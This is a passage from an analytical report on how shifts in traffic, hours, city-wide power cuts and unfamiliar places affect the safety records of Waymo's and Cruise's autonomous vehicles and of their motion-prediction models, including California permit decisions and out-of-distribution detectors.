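Waymo's disengagement rate had halved once before without a lockdown, from 0.18 per 1,000 miles in 2017 to 0.09 in 2018 (Waymo, 2019). In 2021 it rose to 0.126, almost four times the 2020 figure, according to techyes' *California autonomous cars miles disengagement waymo cruise 2021*, a reposted news article. The article's count of 292 disengagements is consistent with the 2.3 million miles given in Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *California DMV stats reveal autonomous driving safety efforts*. Waymo attributed the increase to a new vehicle, but traffic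 was also returning in 2021, so the new vehicle cannot be assumed to explain all of it. The fall in 2020 cannot be credited entirely to better software for the same reason, since traffic changed then too.

The effects of the remaining two factors, place and operators, are no easier to measure. Waymo added test locations in 2020, and unfamiliar roads can raise the disengagement rate, as Sinha, Chand and colleagues note in *Crash and disengagement data of autonomous vehicles on public roads in California* (2021). Abuelsamid observed that operators had no standard for when to take over and that some companies were more cautious than others.

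### Collisions from behind

Tan uses collisions to study the change in traffic. A driver who hits a test vehicle from behind is usually at fault, and collision reports identify these crashes clearly. Tan assumes that automated driving either stayed the same or improved, and infers that a change in the share of such crashes must come from how people around the test vehicles were driving.

The study compares two 439-day periods on either side of 19 March 2020, the later one ending on 31 May 2021. Tan began with 311 collision reports going back to 2014 and removed 114 in which a person was driving the automated vehicle, five in which the automated vehicle was at fault, and a few others, including one caused by a golf ball. Of the remaining collisions, 105 fell within the two periods, and another vehicle was at fault in each.

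| | Rear-end, before | Other, before | Rear-end share | Rear-end, after | Other, after | Rear-end share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 13 | 8 | 62% | 7 | 1 | 88% |
| Cruise | 16 | 34 | 32% | 8 | 5 | 62% |
| Other companies | 3 | 3 | 50% | 5 | 2 | 71% |
| All | 32 | 45 | 42% | 20 | 8 | 71% |

Boschloo's test, which suits small tables of counts, gave p = 0.003 for the rise from 42% to 71%. Tan used the one-sided version, which tests only for an increase, after noticing that the share had gone up. A two-sided test gives about 0.007, so the change still looks real.

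A different mix of companies could in principle have produced it, because Waymo's cars had a higher rear-end share than Cruise's from the start. To check, keep each company's later share but weight it by that company's number of collisions in the earlier period:

(21 × 0.875 + 50 × 0.615 + 6 × 0.714) ÷ 77 = 0.69

This small-scale reweighting lowers the figure only from 71% to 69%, so the mix of companies accounts for about two of the 30 percentage points.

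The share of rear-end collisions rose even though their number fell from 32 to 20, because all other types, such as sideswipes and turning collisions, fell more sharply, from 45 to 8. Tan's paper attributes the higher share to traffic patterns and to more erratic or distracted drivers, but worse human driving is an odd explanation for 37 fewer collisions of the other types.

Better software is a more natural explanation. An ADS that learns to leave room for a car drifting out of its lane, or to brake for one turning across its path, avoids collisions that would have been the other driver's fault. It can do much less about a car approaching from behind. Tan allows for improvement but assumes it would affect every type of collision equally. If it doesn't, the rear-end share can rise even when the people around the test cars drive exactly as before. Thin traffic could also raise that share,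 since sideswipes are less likely when fewer cars are alongside. Cruise alone accounts for 29 of the 37 missing collisions, so a change in its software, routes or procedures is at least as plausible as a change in drivers across the state.

Collisions per mile would help to choose between these explanations, but Tan's mileage data end in November 2020, six months before the collision data. Rear-end collisions per mile would have risen only if mileage dropped by more than 37.5% between the two periods, and the rate for other types would have held steady only if it dropped by 82%. Neither is likely, because mileage fell by 29% between the two reporting years, and in 2021 it recovered to about 4 million miles, according to Inside Autonomous Vehicles. The test cars were therefore probably struck from behind no more often per mile than before, and perhaps less often. The DMV has since published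 the mileage for 2021, so an analyst could now calculate the actual rates by month and company.

Crashes between human drivers in Detroit shifted in the opposite direction. *Impact of COVID-19 on City-Scale Transportation and Safety* (2020) finds that rear-end crashes fell from 27.8% of the total in January and February 2020 to 21.4% between March and June, while angle crashes rose from 18.1% to 23.3%. Rear-end crashes are usually more common in heavy traffic, so one would expect them to fall on empty roads. Detroit differs from San Francisco, and crashes between human drivers differ from crashes into test cars, but the comparison makes it harder to read Tan's result as a general effect of the lockdown on driving.

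The small counts matter most when companies are analysed separately. The share rose by 30 points at Cruise and 26 at Waymo, but Tan finds the change significant only for Cruise (p = 0.030, compared with 0.119 for Waymo). The p-values differ largely because Waymo had only eight collisions in the later period. Tan suggests that some companies may already handle a shifting environment better than others, but eight collisions are too few to show that Waymo's cars did.

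Tan's starting figure of 42% is also lower than other counts from the same DMV reports. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) classes 62% of 168 crashes between 2014 and 2019 as rear-end. Sinha and colleagues, whose crash data stop on 10 March 2020, just before the lockdown, find 61%. Both include crashes in which the automated vehicle was at fault, and Sinha and colleagues also include cars under manual control, so the figures are not directly comparable. But if 62% of Tan's kind of collision were ordinarily rear-end, chance alone would produce 20 or more rear-end collisions out of 28 about one time in five. The contrast between 2019 and 2020 may then be due more to an unusual 2019, when Cruise had 34 collisions of other types, than to an unusual 2020.

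Finally, the later period covers a range of traffic conditions, from the emptied streets of spring 2020 to May 2021, when much of the traffic had returned. There were 28 collisions in all, too few to divide the period further.

### Waymo's Phoenix record

Waymo left most of the pandemic out of its published safety record. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) lists every contact between a Waymo car and another object or person in part of the Phoenix area from January 2019 to September 2020. Almost all of the driving it covers, however, is the 6.1 million miles with a trained operator at the wheel, and those miles all come from 2019. According to a footnote, Waymo excluded such miles from 2020 because traffic in the area during the pandemic was not representative of other periods.

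Only the driverless miles continue into 2020. They total 65,000, about 1% of all miles, and Schwall and colleagues report them as a single figure, so readers cannot separate the lockdown months from the rest. The only collision in these miles happened in September 2020, when another car rear-ended the Waymo vehicle. Waymo chose the end date to include this collision, which if anything makes the driverless rate look worse. One collision in 65,000 miles is 1.5 per 100,000, with a 95% interval from about 0.04 to 8.6, which is too wide to reveal even a large effect of the lockdown.

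The 2019 miles also show how test drivers affect collision statistics. Whenever an operator took over, Waymo simulated what would have happened if the car had carried on by itself. In more than 99.9% of cases there was no contact. The paper counts the remaining cases alongside the real collisions, which gives 47 events, 18 actual and 29 simulated. Rear-end collisions made up 14 of the actual events but only two of the simulated ones. Operators had prevented nearly all the collisions with cars that were turning or crossing, but could seldom do anything about a car coming up from behind.

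The rear-end share is therefore 78% among the actual events and 34% among all 47, for the same cars on the same streets. California's collision reports contain only actual collisions. If companies told their operators to take over sooner after the restart, Tan's rear-end share would have risen even if neither the software nor the surrounding drivers had changed. No one has shown that companies did this, but the effect is large enough to matter.

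Tan's exclusions may also inflate the share of crashes in which the test car was rear-ended. In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, 26 of 145 San Francisco crashes between December 2019 and November 2022 happened just after the system had disengaged, when the car was in conventional mode. Tan excludes crashes in conventional mode, which probably removes cases like these. Operators are more likely to grab the wheel for a hazard ahead than for one behind, so the excluded crashes would mostly be of other types.

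Leaving out 2020 kept unusual traffic from affecting Waymo's figures but made them older. Schwall and colleagues say that their results mainly represent the software of 2019. They could have run the newest software through the 2019 disengagements, which would have held the traffic constant while the software changed, as the annual disengagement rates do not. They decided against it because engineers had already used those disengagements to improve the newer software, so its results on them could mislead. A fair comparison would need situations from 2019 that engineers had not used to develop the newer software.

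## San Francisco: a night-only driverless permit and a large power cut

Waymo could leave the pandemic out of its Phoenix record because it was describing past driving. Regulators who license a service have to judge future driving, which may happen in conditions the record hardly covers. San Francisco has had two such cases. In 2023 Cruise asked to extend its paid night service to the whole day, and in December 2025 a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of the city while Waymo's cars were on the road.

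### Cruise's permits

A company needs permission from two agencies to sell driverless rides in California. The DMV decides where and when the vehicles may drive, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) licenses the passenger service. In June 2022, the CPUC's *Resolution TL-19137* allowed Cruise to charge for rides without a driver on selected streets between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. According to the CPUC announcement, Cruise could use at most 30 cars, drive no faster than 30 mph, and not operate in heavy rain, fog or smoke, or in hail, sleet or snow.

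These limits applied only to rides that were both paid and driverless. The CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023), which decided Cruise's request for longer hours, describes what the company was already allowed to do.

| Type of ride | Before 10 August 2023 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Paid, no driver | Limited areas, 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. | Whole city, all hours |
| Paid, safety driver present | Whole city, all hours | Unchanged |
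| Free, no driver | Whole city, all hours | Unchanged |

The commission approved the request by three votes to one and approved a similar one from Waymo the same day, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023). Cruise could now also drive paying passengers at up to 35 mph.

According to the CPUC's *Reporters' Transcript* (2023), Cruise had told the commissioners three days earlier that they were voting on fares, not the number of cars. This was correct, which weakens the idea that the cars had never driven by day. But fares give a company a reason to drive more in the busy hours, and Cruise planned to start with 100 vehicles and add more as it saw fit.

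### The safety record before the vote

The commission wrote that it found Cruise's safety record encouraging, as the company had reported five collisions under its driverless permit since June 2022, none with injuries. The commission did not say how far the cars had driven. SFMTA's *San Francisco's Comments on the Draft Resolution* (2023), a joint filing by the city's transport agency and two other local bodies, lists 87,283 miles that Cruise had reported under the permit up to February 2023. That was about 10% of the roughly 875,000 miles reported under all its permits, and the true share was lower because the total included DMV figures only up to November 2022. Some of the 87,283 miles may also have come from daytime rides with a safety driver, since the commission's data did not appear to separate these from driverless rides.

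Five collisions in 87,283 miles is one every 17,457 miles (the filing prints 17,546), or 57 per million miles, with a 95% interval of 19 to 134. Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark* reports 64.9 per million miles for the human ride-hail drivers discussed in the first section. Even if both sides counted collisions in the same way, the commission's five collisions are too few to show whether Cruise's cars crashed a third as often as those drivers or twice as often.

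Cruise relied on a larger set of miles, its first million driverless ones, which it completed by February 2023. It listed 36 collisions in those miles, one of them with a reported injury. Compared with human ride-hail drivers "in a comparable driving environment", it claimed 54% fewer collisions, 92% fewer in which its car was the main contributor, and 73% fewer with a meaningful risk of injury. It repeated these percentages to the commissioners in August, when it had driven more than 3 million miles.

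The human driving data dated from 2016 to 2018 and covered all of San Francisco except some faster roads. The comparison therefore matched the city and the kind of work, but Cruise described no adjustment for the hour of day and published no breakdown of its own miles by hour.

The percentages also depended on the human benchmark. In September 2023, after the vote, Cruise's *Two-year study focuses on driving behavior of ridehail drivers in San Francisco* (2023) raised the claimed reduction in collisions from 54% to 65%. The earlier claim used a human rate of a little over 50 collisions per million miles, and the later one used 64.9. Both imply about 23 Cruise collisions in the same million miles, so the increase came entirely from the higher human estimate. The 23 is lower than the full count of 36 presumably because Cruise left out light contacts that the human study would have missed.

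### The missing split by hour

Nobody published the share of Cruise's miles that came from quiet night streets. The paid driverless miles were at most a tenth of the total, but the free and test miles could also have been driven at night. The share matters because Waymo met 65% fewer pedestrians, 85% fewer cyclists and 83% fewer motorcyclists in San Francisco late at night. A record made mostly at night would contain little evidence of how the cars behave around these road users. But it might not make the cars look safer than they are, because human drivers in the city crash more often per mile in the evening and at night than on average.

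The city had times for 231 reported incidents involving Cruise's driverless cars, including blocked lanes, erratic driving and intrusions into emergency scenes. About 62% happened between 7 p.m. and midnight, 19% between midnight and 7 a.m., and only 12% during the morning and afternoon peaks. According to the filing, this may just reflect when the cars were driving.

The missing mileage is needed to tell whether day or night driving had more incidents per mile. If Cruise drove 81% of its miles between 7 p.m. and 7 a.m., matching the share of incidents in those hours, the two rates were equal. If it drove 95% of its miles in those hours, daytime driving had about 4.5 times as many incidents per mile as night driving. If it drove 60%, daytime driving had about a third as many. The incident count is consistent with all three, and the decision to allow daytime driving depends on which is right.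 Uneven reporting adds to the uncertainty, because more people are around to notice a stopped car at noon than at 3 a.m.

The harm from an incident also varies by hour. Cruise told the commissioners that its staff retrieved 177 stuck cars in almost 2.1 million driverless miles between 1 January and 18 July 2023, about one every 11,500 miles, and that the rate had improved to one every 30,000 miles in June. That is a real improvement if the cars were driving in similar conditions throughout. But a car stuck in front of a tram at 5 p.m. delays far more people than one on an empty street, so even an unchanged rate could have meant more disruption after the extension. The city made this argument when it asked the commission to keep driverless service out of downtown and peak hours at first.

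### The commission's reasons

The city also calculated that Cruise had 506 injury crashes per 100 million miles with the automated system engaged, based on four crashes in about 790,000 miles between June and November 2022. It concluded that this rate was 6.3 times the national average of 80 injuries per 100 million miles.

The commission rejected the comparison because it covered too few miles and used a national average without adjusting for type of road or surroundings. It added that a safety driver had been present in three of the four crashes and that other vehicles had hit the Cruise car from behind in three. The objection about surroundings is the strongest. The human benchmark that Kusano and colleagues used for Waymo was 2.80 injury crashes per million miles, 3.5 times the national figure the city used. At that rate, human drivers would have had 2.2 injury crashes on average over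 the same distance, and would have four or more by chance about 18% of the time.

The same objection applies to the commission's own evidence, since it had called Cruise's safety record good based on five collisions, without giving the distance driven or a benchmark. The city had asked the commission to collect better data before deciding. The commission agreed that it needed them, but chose to collect them through a separate rulemaking while the service expanded.

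The crash record mattered little legally because the commission's rules did not make approval depend on past performance. They required a complete and reasonable passenger safety plan and a DMV-approved ODD, and Cruise had both. Cruise argued that the DMV was responsible for judging its cars' technical performance, and the commission likewise declined to narrow an ODD that the DMV had approved for the whole city at all hours. The city replied that the DMV's approval set the maximum extent of the service and that the commission could allow less.

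Applying a per-mile record from restricted hours to the whole day requires an argument that the rate will hold in the other hours. Cruise was in a good position to make that argument because it had carried passengers by day for free and could have published its miles and collisions by hour, but the commission did not require it to. The commission also did not require a gradual extension of the kind the city proposed, which would have produced more daytime miles, if Cruise had too few, before the whole fleet depended on the rate holding.

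### After the vote

Lee (2023), in *Are self-driving cars already safer than human drivers?*, reports that two Cruise cars had serious crashes within hours of each other a week after the vote. The next day the DMV told Cruise to halve its driverless fleet while the agency investigated. The city meanwhile applied for a rehearing. In the application, published by the county transport authority (SFCTA, 2023), it objected that the commission had imposed no conditions even though driverless cars had impeded first responders more than 50 times. Later that year a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, regulators withdrew the company's permit, and Cruise eventually ceased operations, according to a Reuters report in Cyprus Mail, *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

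None of these sources attributes the crashes to the change of hours. Cruise's driverless cars could already be on any street at any time before the vote, and without Cruise's mileage by hour from before and after it, an outsider can't tell whether the decision changed the risk. Neither these crashes nor an autumn without any would prove whether the city was right about daytime driving.

### The power cut of December 2025

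On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Jacobs reports in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* that Waymo had more than 800 cars in the Bay Area. Many of them stopped at junctions with their hazard lights flashing and stayed there.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and then takes a turn. Sometimes a car also sends a request for a remote employee to confirm its choice before it moves. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution in its early deployment and says that they worked well in smaller power cuts.

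The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But so many sent confirmation requests at once that a backlog formed, and some waited in the junction while traffic built up around them. Mass Transit's *CA* (2026), a reprinted San Francisco Chronicle article, reports that the mayor texted Waymo's co-chief executive at 5:46 p.m. about a car blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo suspended the service at 6 p.m. and resumed it the next day.

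Waymo's account gives no figures for the requests, the staff who answered them or the delays. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by Fast Company magazine, reports that Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more nearly 1,600 times that day, that people had to move about 60 of the cars by hand, and that emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times. These figures are second-hand, and jams that would have held up any driver probably caused some of the long stops. If the figures are roughly right, the cars made one long stop for every four or five dark signals they crossed.

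The City and County of San Francisco had warned of a similar problem in its slides for the August 2023 hearing, *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023). The slides list signal outages among the situations in which driverless cars needed to respond faster to people directing traffic. The city explained that a traffic officer cannot safely leave a junction to discuss a single car with a remote adviser.

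### Why simultaneous requests are different

Suppose remote staff can answer 10 requests a minute. If 1,200 requests arrive over three months, that is about 13 a day, and nearly every car gets an answer at once. If the same 1,200 arrive within an hour, 20 come in each minute and only 10 get answers. The backlog after t minutes is

(20 − 10) × t

which makes 600 cars after an hour. The last car in the queue then waits another 60 minutes. Nothing about the individual car has changed, and the number of requests per mile over the three months is identical.

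The real situation was probably worse than this calculation suggests, because waiting cars can block each other. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, observed that some robotaxis were blocking others. If staff answer requests in order of arrival, they may clear a car that still cannot move because the one in front is waiting for its own answer. To clear such a jam, someone has to decide which car should go first.

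A rate per mile does not show this clustering. If 800 cars each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting stuck on any given day, independently of each other, an average of 0.8 cars get stuck a day, and a day with 10 or more should come about once in 70 million days. If instead a shared cause stops all 800 cars on one day in 1,000 and none on any other, the daily average and the rate per mile are the same, but the city occasionally has 800 blocked lanes at once.

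Waymo's post about the power cut cites more than 100 million driverless miles. Averaged over that distance, the 1,600 long stops come to no more than 16 per million miles, and the 60 cars that people moved by hand come to about one per 1.7 million miles. By that measure, Waymo did far better than Cruise, which had to retrieve a car every 11,500 miles in 2023. But Waymo's 60 retrievals happened in one evening and kept emergency services busy when the city most needed them.

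Additional miles help much less with events of this kind. The usual confidence interval treats each stop as independent evidence, but the 1,600 stops had one cause, so they amount to a single observation of how the fleet copes with a large power cut. Doubling the fleet doubles the miles without adding a second power cut, and it also doubles the number of cars that may request help in the next one.

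Waymo had records of cars crossing dark signals in smaller power cuts, so this was not simply a case of missing overlap, in the first section's terms. Reweighting those records to represent a day with thousands of dark signals would still have given the wrong answer, because the risk at each signal had itself changed. A car's delay now depended on how many other cars were requesting help. This was a change of behaviour, and it came from the fleet's own operation as well as from the streets. The city had made a related point in a footnote to its 2023 filing. Cruise said that each car benefited from what the whole fleet had learned, and the city answered that the whole fleet might also share each car's weaknesses.

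### Waymo's changes and the regulators' response

Waymo said within days that it was sending its cars more information about regional power cuts so they could cross dark junctions more decisively. It also promised to revise its emergency procedures and its training for first responders. The software update reduces the number of requests entering the queue described above. This is a sensible remedy, but it could lead to more mistakes if some of the confirmation checks were preventing them, and Waymo published no estimate of how many were. Its post does not mention adding remote staff. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, told Reuters that the federal government should regulate remote operations and require backup capacity for catastrophic failures.

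Both California regulators said they were looking into the power cut. The DMV added that it was drafting standards for remote drivers and discussing emergency response with the companies. The rules it adopted in April 2026 require companies to report immobilised vehicles, which tells outsiders more about such events than collision reports do. But the reports can reveal a fleet-wide failure only if they give the time and place of each stop, because a monthly total is the same whether 60 cars stopped together or two stopped each day.

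Waymo continued to grow after the power cut. In August 2026 the CPUC approved an expansion across the Bay Area and Los Angeles and into Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*). In November Waymo had to stop driving on California's freeways after encounters with construction zones (KTVU, 2026, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*). The order was unrelated to the power cut, but both involved temporary conditions on roads where the cars were otherwise allowed to drive.

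A day later, heavy rain flooded streets around the Bay Area. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* describes one car blocking a flooded junction in San Francisco and another disabled elsewhere in the city. Waymo had followed the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, then paused the service around 11 a.m. Two reported cars is a much better result than December's, although the events are too different to compare directly. Withdrawing the cars is good for safety, but it also means the record includes few miles from such days.

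Unlike a storm, the substation fire came without warning. Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, argued after the power cut that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. Driving in ordinary conditions can't provide that proof, however many miles the cars cover. An operator could instead run a drill that simulates requests from every car at once, with the usual number of staff on duty and part of the mobile network switched off, and measure how long the last car waits for a response.

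## Motion prediction models in cities, weather and manoeuvres missing from their training data

Remote staff can help a stopped car, but a moving car must respond on its own to what other road users do in the next few seconds. Many automated systems use a motion prediction model, a neural network that uses the recent tracks of nearby vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians to forecast where they will go. The planner, the software that chooses the car's path and speed, then acts on the forecast. The network learns from recorded driving, so gaps in the recordings can make its forecasts worse.

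### How a forecast depends on past traffic

A typical model receives a map and each road user's positions over the last two to five seconds. The network's encoder condenses them into a list of numbers, and its decoder turns the list into several possible paths, each with a probability. The model needs several paths because a driver who approaches a T-junction without indicating may turn either way. Malinin, Gal and colleagues explain in *Shifts* (2021) that the planner needs the forecast early because a car takes time to change speed. If the model wrongly forecasts that a neighbouring car will stay in its lane, the planner may steer into the space that car is about to enter. If it wrongly forecasts that the car will change lanes, the ADS brakes unnecessarily.

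Sparse traffic disproportionately removes the most difficult examples from the training data. Suppose traffic falls to 40% of its usual density and the vehicles are spread at random. A test car then passes about 40% as many vehicles per mile. But a merge into a gap between two cars requires both to be close by at once, and such pairs occur about 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% as often. Recordings that would normally contain 10,000 of these merges would contain 1,600. Cut-ins also become rare, as do contested crossings, where two road users reach the same spot at about the same moment. Training usually minimises the average error over all recorded scenes, so a model could forecast these few merges badly and still have a low average error.

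### The benchmarks of 2020 and 2021

Around 2020, researchers often tested learned driving models in CARLA, an open-source simulator. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) note in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* that two leading methods succeeded in almost 100% of trials there when trained in one simulated town and tested in another. But the standard challenge let developers train on the same traffic scenarios used for testing. Filos and colleagues therefore built CARNOVEL, a benchmark in which models train in one town and then face roundabouts, hills and turns at unusual angles, none of which occur in the training data.

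Robust imitative planning (RIP) trains several copies of a network on recordings of an expert driver, which in the simulator is a rule-based autopilot. Each copy rates how likely the expert would be to drive a proposed path. The ratings should agree in familiar scenes and diverge in unfamiliar ones, where the training data did little to constrain them, so high variance can warn that a scene is unfamiliar. RIP then chooses the path with either the highest average rating or the highest minimum rating. If three copies rate one path 9, 9 and 1 and another 6, 6 and 5, RIP would choose the first path by average and the second by minimum.

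The table gives the share of trials in which the car reached its destination without an infraction. The older method in the first row uses a single network.

| Method | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep imitative model | 74% | 70% | 20% |
| RIP, best average | 84% | 97.5% | 38% |
| RIP, best worst case | 87% | 87.5% | 42% |

RIP did better on all three tasks but still failed on most roundabouts. On unusual turns, its averaging version had about 40% more infractions per kilometre than the older method, but the standard errors are too large to show whether the difference is real.

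To test whether uncertainty gives warning of a crash, Filos and colleagues collected 50 scenes for each method that ended in a crash and measured the method's uncertainty four seconds earlier. Disagreement between RIP's copies helped predict the crash, but the older method's single likelihood did not. In an adaptive version of RIP, an expert gives a demonstration whenever the disagreement passes a threshold, and the model learns from it immediately. Its success rate rose with the number of demonstrations, but it can lose earlier skills as it learns new ones.

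CARNOVEL changed the shape of the road in a simulator. The Shifts dataset, released a year later by Malinin and colleagues, tests forecasts on real recordings. It contains 600,000 ten-second scenes from the test cars of the Russian company Yandex, covering six locations, three seasons and four kinds of weather. The model receives the first five seconds of a scene and forecasts the other five. All the training scenes come from Moscow, without rain, sleet or snow. The final test has one part that matches these conditions and a second from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor that also includes precipitation. The second part imitates a company's move into a new city, since most developers concentrate their fleets in a few places.

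The baseline models were less accurate on the shifted scenes. For one ensemble of five networks, the average error of the best forecast path rose by 31%, from 0.78 to 1.01 metres. The error at the end of the five seconds rose by 39%.

The dataset also tests whether a model's uncertainty can separate shifted scenes from those that match the training data. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen shifted scene gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen matching one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation 100%. The baselines of Malinin and colleagues scored between 50.9% and 52.8% on the final test, so their uncertainty was almost useless for recognising a new city or snow, even though their forecasts in those conditions were clearly worse. The researchers suggest that traffic may be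 so hard to predict everywhere that uncertainty is high in familiar scenes as well.

### A detector that forecasts the past

Progress on this test was slow at first. A 2023 method that models the distribution of the encoder's outputs reached 56.8%. *Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, April 2026) reports 71.0% with a different approach.

By the time a forecast can be compared with what actually happened, the car has already acted on it. De Vita and colleagues therefore build their detector around a task whose answer is already known. They split each observed track in half and train an additional decoder to forecast the second half from the first. On Shifts, where five seconds of history consist of 25 positions, the decoder forecasts the last 13 from the first 12. They first stretch both halves to the lengths the original model was built for. They keep the original encoder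 frozen, so adding the detector does not change the forecasts that the planner uses.

At run time, the car already has both halves and can calculate the error at once. The warning score comes from the gradient of this error, which measures how steeply the error changes as one nudges the numbers inside the network:

S = ‖∇ₕ L‖

Here L is the error, h is the list of numbers entering the decoder's last layer, and the bars stand for the length of the gradient vector. The gradient should be small when the scene resembles the training data, because training has already adjusted the network to such scenes. It should be large when road users move in an unfamiliar way, because h would have to change a lot to fit what they did.

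A simplified case shows why the gradient can be more informative than the error itself. Suppose the decoder forecasts one position, with centre μ and spread σ, and the road user ends up at y. Leaving out a constant, the error and the size of its slope with respect to μ are

L = (y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ln σ  and  |y − μ| / σ²

At a complicated but familiar junction, the forecast might have a spread of 5 metres and miss by 1 metre, giving an error of 1.63 and a slope of 0.04. On a seemingly simple road, it might have a spread of 0.5 metres and miss by 0.75 metres, giving an error of 0.43 and a slope of 3. The junction has the higher error because its forecast was wide, so the error alone would mark it as the stranger scene. The slope is higher on the simple road, where the forecast was narrow and missed. The real score combines many such slopes.

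This may explain why, in the tests by De Vita and colleagues, the error alone gave an AUROC of 51.0% on Shifts and the gradient at the last layer gave 71.3%. The main result is slightly lower, at 71.0%. The score also depended on where the gradient was taken, with 60.2% at the encoder's output and 58.7% over all the network's parameters. An engineer would have to choose a layer before having any shifted scenes to compare.

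The second test used Argoverse, a public set of recorded vehicle tracks. De Vita and colleagues removed one kind of manoeuvre from the training data, trained a new prediction model on the rest, and checked whether the detector could pick out the missing kind. They did this for right turns, left turns and tracks whose top speed was above the median. In a third test, they used a simple driving simulator to check whether the score could identify collisions one second before impact. The table compares the score's AUROC with that of the best earlier method in each test.

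| Test | Best earlier method | Gradient score |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts, new cities and precipitation | 56.8% | 71.0% |
| Argoverse, right turns | 61.0% | 71.3% |
| Argoverse, left turns | 55.2% | 70.3% |
| Argoverse, fast driving | 70.8% | 79.2% |
| Simulator, merging | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Simulator, intersection | 67.9% | 96.1% |
| Simulator, roundabout | 91.1% | 95.8% |

The Shifts result is the most relevant to a fleet entering a new city, and it was stable when De Vita and colleagues repeated the experiment. But 71% is still far too low for a usable alarm. If the scores of familiar and shifted scenes followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that caught half of the shifted scenes would also flag about 22% of the familiar ones, and a threshold that caught 95% would flag about 81%.

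The Argoverse results are weaker than they look. The removed manoeuvres often produced smaller gradients than the familiar ones, although the method assumes the opposite, and the results varied more between runs. De Vita and colleagues suspect that training failed to converge properly after they removed so much data, which is plausible because the speed test alone removed about half of the tracks. Where the order is reversed, the method achieves a high AUROC only if low scores are treated as the warning. An analyst can discover the reversal afterwards using labelled scenes, which aren't available to a car on the road.

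The simulator results are much better, but the task is easier because the vehicles are often already moving abnormally one second before a collision. The test also contained as many collisions as safe episodes, whereas in real traffic nearly every alarm would concern a scene without a collision. A one-second warning could soften many impacts but would often come too late to prevent them. A car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres in that time and would take 1.7 seconds to stop even under hard braking at 8 m/s².

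Computing the score takes three to four milliseconds, which is fast enough for a car that updates its plans ten times a second. A more basic limit is that the score uses only movement the car has already observed. If a driver behaves normally for five seconds and then runs a red light, the earlier movement may not raise the score.

### Monitoring the camera images

Tracks leave out much of what makes a scene unusual, such as fog or a strange object on the road. Keser and colleagues monitor the camera image instead. A vision foundation model, which is a large network already trained on a broad collection of images, converts every image in the driving system's training data into a list of numbers. A statistical model then learns which lists are common, and a new image counts as unfamiliar if its list would be rare. The monitor doesn't need access to the driving software's internal workings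 or examples of the shifts it might meet.

One study compared four foundation models and five ways of describing the distribution of familiar data, which were daytime street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset. The best combination had an AUROC of 95% on real images with unexpected objects in the road. Seven earlier methods, which use the internals or output of a particular driving network, scored between 50% and 80% on the same images. The performance of the strongest of the seven, which also uses gradients, depended heavily on the kind of shift. It reached 98% on dense artificial fog but only 45% on artificially inserted objects, slightly worse than guessing.

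The best monitor also missed some subtler changes. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, it caught every image with dense artificial fog but missed 36% of those with light fog. It caught nearly all images with artificial raindrops on the lens but missed about a third of those taken in real rain with a clear lens. Tests on artificial weather may therefore overstate how well such a monitor works on the road.

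Keser and colleagues then checked whether perception software made more errors on unfamiliar images. They took networks trained on Cityscapes to label each pixel as road, car, pedestrian and so on, and ran them on street scenes from India. For one of these networks, the average overlap between its labels and the correct ones was 43.6% on all images and 49.4% on the quarter that the monitor scored as most familiar. The score carries information about errors, but discarding three quarters of the images improved the overlap by less than six percentage points. A car can't discard most of what its camera records, so in practice it could use the score only to decide when to slow down or seek help.

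### Traffic density in training and testing

The benchmarks above vary places, weather and manoeuvres. The experiments closest to the lockdown, which train a model in one density of traffic and test it in another, are uncommon. *Learning a Robust Multiagent Driving Policy for Traffic Congestion Reduction* reports that most research before 2021 tested learned driving policies in the same conditions they were trained in.

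Lin, Xie and Liu (2024) give the clearest numbers in *Autonomous Vehicle Decision and Control through Reinforcement Learning with Traffic Flow Randomization*. They trained two versions of a simulated car by trial and error on a two-lane motorway with about 11 vehicles per kilometre. One version trained among vehicles that all followed the same driving rules with the same settings. The other trained among vehicles whose settings varied, including their top speed, following distance and willingness to change lanes. Both versions then drove 1,000 test runs at each of three traffic levels in a more realistic simulation. The table shows the share of runs without a collision, with the traffic level from training in the first column of results.

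| Training traffic | 0.14 vehicles entering per second | 0.18 | 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical drivers | 98.9% | 93.9% | 66.5% |
| Varied drivers | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.9% |

With 43% more traffic, collisions for the version trained among identical drivers rose from 11 to 335 per 1,000 runs. It rarely crashed at the density where a developer would normally have tested it (first column), so that test would not have revealed the problem. The other version had never trained in denser traffic either, but training among varied drivers was enough to protect it. This is encouraging because developers can vary simulated drivers even when their recordings come from light traffic.

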